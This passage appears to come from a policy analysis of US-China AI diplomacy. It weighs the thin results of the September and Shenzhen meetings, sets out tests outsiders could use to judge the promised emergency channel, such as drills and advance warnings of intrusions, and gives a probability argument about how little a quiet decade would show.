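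The Center for American Progress had listed five results it wanted in September, and the governments delivered roughly one and a half. They agreed to an emergency line and promised another meeting, but didn't set up a working group on slowing development. They also didn't define what counts as a genuine security threat, commit to publishing safety research or issue a joint statement on loss of control. Even a strong supporter of talks would have to say this was a small result, although the think tank had asked for a lot.

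After Shenzhen in November, the analysts CNA interviewed focused mainly on whether the wider thaw would last. Before the September summit, Harding had proposed judging such meetings by whether China keeps its promises rather than by the number of new agreements. The AI results from Shenzhen were poor by that standard, but China was not solely at fault, since both governments seem to have let the promised November session slip.

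### Tests that outsiders can apply

| Test | What would count as a pass | Position in early December 2026 | What a pass would not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings on schedule | A dated session with named officials from both sides | One known session, in New York; no known separate session in November | That anyone learned or changed anything |
| A working channel | Each government names the office in charge, and both complete an unannounced drill | Neither has named an office | That anyone would answer during a dispute over Taiwan |
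| A real notification | A warning that arrives before the victim finds the intrusion | None known | That the sender also reports its most embarrassing incidents |
| Matching words | The same commitment in both governments' texts | Met for the dialogue and channel; not met for the Shenzhen military pledge | That either side complies |
| Separation from other disputes | An AI session goes ahead soon after a new sanction or arms sale | Partly met, since the presidents discussed AI days after the chip rule | That the next dispute will go the same way |

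Some failures would be just as visible, such as China canceling a session over Taiwan or American officials offering to delay a safety measure in return for soybean purchases. The worst would be for one government to discover that the other had known about an intrusion for weeks and said nothing. A deadline would make the tests harder to evade. If the two sides have not completed a drill by September 2027, a year after they announced the channel, it will be fair to conclude that they cared more about announcing it than about having it work.

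A drill is the most informative test for now, because it requires offices, staff and authority to reply, and the governments could stage one. A real warning would be much better evidence, but the governments might keep it secret. An unused channel could mean either that no serious incident has happened or that someone is hiding one.

None of these tests can show that the talks have prevented a disaster. Suppose that without a channel there is a 5% chance each year of a dangerous misunderstanding over AI, and that the channel halves it. The chance of ten quiet years is about 60% without the channel and 78% with it. A quiet decade would be very weak evidence that the channel works, because it is only 1.3 times as likely with a working channel as with a useless one. A single misunderstanding would not prove the channel useless either, since a working channel would prevent only half of them.
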